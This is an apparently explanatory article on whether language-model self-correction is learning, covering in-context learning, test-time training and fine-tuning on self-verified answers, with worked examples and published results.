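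De Wynter tested how well four models meet this standard by giving them up to 100 examples of each of nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros. The tasks used artificial data to limit the help from pretraining. About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned the task could score at most 95%. With the best prompt for each task, average accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string but only 61% for recognising a reversed string. Accuracy usually peaked with 50 to 100 examples. It fell as the test data became less like the examples in the prompt, most steeply with chain-of-thought prompts. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but a weak form of it.

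This result doesn't transfer directly to self-correction, because a PAC learner receives examples with labels from outside, while a self-correcting model has a draft and its own evaluation of it. De Wynter also excluded reasoning models and prompting methods that call the model several times. The paper sets aside theories from psychology that require a learner to store knowledge and retrieve it after an arbitrary time, because in-context learning doesn't do this. By those theories, neither in-context learning nor prompted self-correction is learning.

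### Training during inference

Test-time training does update weights while a model is in use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, define it as any training that sets up a learning problem for an individual test case. It doesn't have to be self-supervised. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, which generated easier versions of each Olympiad problem and trained on them with reinforcement learning before solving the original.

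Tandon and colleagues' own method treats the prompt as training text and takes gradient steps on the next-token loss, as in pretraining. Suppose a model can use only the latest word to predict the next one. A long report mentions "Dr Okafor", and the model gives "Okafor" a probability of 0.001 after "Dr", for a loss of 6.91. If the update raises that probability to 0.05, the loss is 3.00 the next time the name appears. The update has stored the name in the model's weights, so the model can use it even though the earlier sentence is no longer in its input.

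In the full method, the model can still attend to the last 8,000 tokens or so, and the program updates the weights once per thousand tokens, or about 128 times for a prompt of 128,000. It changes only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second, frozen feed-forward layer to protect what the model learned in pretraining. The developers train the starting weights so that these updates will work well.

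A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted long texts slightly better than a standard transformer and read a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast. But it was poor at exact recall. When the researchers hid a long random identifier in a text of that length, the standard model retrieved it 64% of the time and the test-time-trained model 3%. A model trained this way would probably do badly if it had to check its answer against a figure from far back in the prompt.

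The idea also works on models that weren't built for it. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which updating all of a model's weights on the test text lowered its perplexity from 18.3 to 16.4. The paper extends the approach to masked diffusion models, using their denoising loss on the document they are processing. Unlike the token revision in the table, this would be masked prediction that updates the weights during inference.

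Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, add temporary weight updates to released models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Their method raised the scores of four models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on a set of long-context tests. Its target is the model's own hidden state at the next position instead of the next token, so the targets depend on the model as well as the data, as in deep clustering.

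### When the model trains on its own words

Reading a prompt in this way is self-supervised learning, but it isn't self-correction, because the model is learning from someone else's text. Tandon and colleagues' program also updates the weights on the model's own output once that output fills a batch, which they call "self-training", in quotation marks. In their test, a standard language model assigned higher probability to the resulting continuations of books than to those of an ordinary transformer, but they didn't measure whether training on its own output made the model more accurate.

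There is a mathematical reason to doubt that it would. Suppose a model gives the correct yogurt bill of $75 a probability of 0.7 and the wrong bill of $37.50 a probability of 0.3. In terms of the log-odds of the right answer, a training step on a sample of "$75" pushes them up in proportion to 0.3, and a step on "$37.50" pushes them down in proportion to 0.7. The average push is

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

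This holds for any probabilities, as long as the program samples at temperature 1. Any single step still makes the model more likely to repeat whichever answer it happened to write, such as $37.50. To learn which answer is right, the model needs a signal that differs between right and wrong answers, such as a reliable critique. Tandon and colleagues suggest that future systems could train on a filtered or rephrased version of recent text, or on a review of it. That would combine self-correction with learning during inference.

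### Layers that learn as they read

In another design, the updates are part of the network itself. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replace attention with layers that each contain a small model f with weights W. When a token x arrives, the layer takes a gradient step to reduce

ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

The matrices θ_K and θ_V produce two partial views of the token, and f learns to predict one from the other. Ordinary training sets these matrices, and they stay fixed during inference. W changes with every token or small batch of tokens, and each new text starts from the same initial W.

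For example, if W is 0, the input view is 1 and the target view is 2, the loss is 4. With a step size of 0.25, one update raises W to 1 and lowers the loss to 1. This calculation uses unlabelled data, computes a target from them and updates W to reduce a loss. Yet Sun and colleagues call W "merely a hidden state, not a parameter", because it is a temporary value that the layer computes from the text. In the terminology used so far, only the initial value of W is a weight.

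Sun and colleagues also prove that updating weights and reading context can be the same computation. If f is linear, W starts at zero, the step size is one half and the program computes every gradient at the starting value of W, the layer gives the same output as linear attention, a simplified kind of attention. Suppose two tokens have input views of 1 and 3 and target views of 2 and 1. The gradient steps add 1 × 2 and 3 × 1 to W, which becomes 5. Linear attention adds up the same products, so the layer can be described as either training or attention.

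A second proof, which covers standard attention, is perhaps the best argument that self-correction is learning. Some learning methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, have no weights to update and instead compare each new case with stored examples. Sun and colleagues show that standard attention is equivalent to such a method, with the tokens in the context as the stored examples. On this view, a model that reads its draft and critique is adding to its training data.

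But this is also true of a model that reads a shopping list. The weight-patch theorem has the same limitation, since it applies to any text, which it shows to be equivalent to a temporary change in the weights. If these equivalences make self-correction a form of learning, they do the same for all reading, and a revision that spoils a right answer counts as learning as much as one that repairs a wrong answer. The equivalences also don't make a critique a more reliable target.

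### Training on self-checked answers

Fine-tuning a model on its own corrected answers is learning by any of these definitions. It is closer to pseudo-labelling in Lee's sense than to masked prediction, because a wrong answer that passes the check becomes a wrong target. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested a version that selects answers instead of revising them. The model wrote eight solutions to each question, then checked each one by reconstructing the question from it, looking for factual or logical errors, and judging whether it was correct. The model repeated every check five times, and the program kept only solutions that passed them all. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on those solutions, without using known answers, other models or tools.

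They also applied the same checks during inference, without training. This takes up to 168 calls per problem, eight to write the solutions and 160 to check them. The table compares the results on two mathematics competitions, in per cent.

| Qwen3 model | Test | Original, 1 call | Fine-tuned, 1 call | Checks during inference, up to 168 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | AIME 2026 | 9.7 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
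| 0.6B | HMMT | 6.7 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| 4B | AIME 2026 | 59.3 | 69.3 | 68.0 |
| 4B | HMMT | 39.3 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| 8B | AIME 2026 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| 8B | HMMT | 42.3 | 48.7 | 47.0 |

The last two columns differ only slightly, and on AIME, which has 30 problems, the 4B model leads by less than half a problem. The main advantage of fine-tuning is that the model keeps the benefit of the checks without repeating them.

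The results depended heavily on how the answers were checked. In programming, training the 4B model on unfiltered answers made it worse than the original on both tests. In mathematics, asking only whether each answer was correct produced an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the three-stage check.

In the yogurt example, suppose a check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The average push towards the right answer is now 0.9 × 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.21, or 0.126 instead of zero, and 87.5% of the accepted answers are right. But if the model misreads the problem in the same way when it checks, it may accept every wrong answer. The average push is then −0.021, so training makes the right answer less likely.

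### What depends on the label

Whether to call self-correction "learning" matters mainly because people expect learning to last. A user who sees a model fix a mistake may assume that it won't make the same mistake tomorrow. But with fixed weights and a new context, the model is just as likely to repeat the mistake, and correcting it takes the same amount of computation again. Lee and Liang started with 53,125 mathematics questions, so building their training data could take up to 8.9 million calls. After fine-tuning, each problem needs one call instead of 168, so the calls saved would equal those used to build the data after about 53,000 problems, not counting the computation for fine-tuning itself.

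Gains can also persist outside the weights. Some systems save functions or mathematical lemmas the model has written and reuse them in later tasks. In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues are sceptical of the reported benefits because many of these studies don't account for the extra computation the systems use. But saved text can clearly carry both corrections and mistakes into a new conversation.

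Errors can build up over several rounds of revision in a single context, but they disappear when that context ends. If training puts them into the weights, they affect every later user, and if developers train the model on its own answers again, it may generate and approve new training answers with the same fault. Lee and Liang warn that training on self-generated data can reinforce systematic mistakes, fit the model to its checker's preferences or make it more confident in flawed reasoning. They didn't measure how these errors grow over repeated rounds of training.

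The label also affects what developers have to test. If the weights are fixed, developers can evaluate the model together with its revision prompt, and the results apply until they change either. Fine-tuning produces a different model, so earlier results no longer apply, even on tasks that the training didn't target. An average improvement can hide a loss on a particular test. Lee and Liang's smallest model gained 9.7 points on one science test but fell from 12.3% to 11.4% on another.

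Test-time training makes evaluation even harder, because the weights depend on what each user has given the model. Developers can't test every resulting version, so they would have to test the update procedure on many kinds of prompts, including text written to cause harmful updates. They would also have to confirm that the program restores the original weights afterwards.
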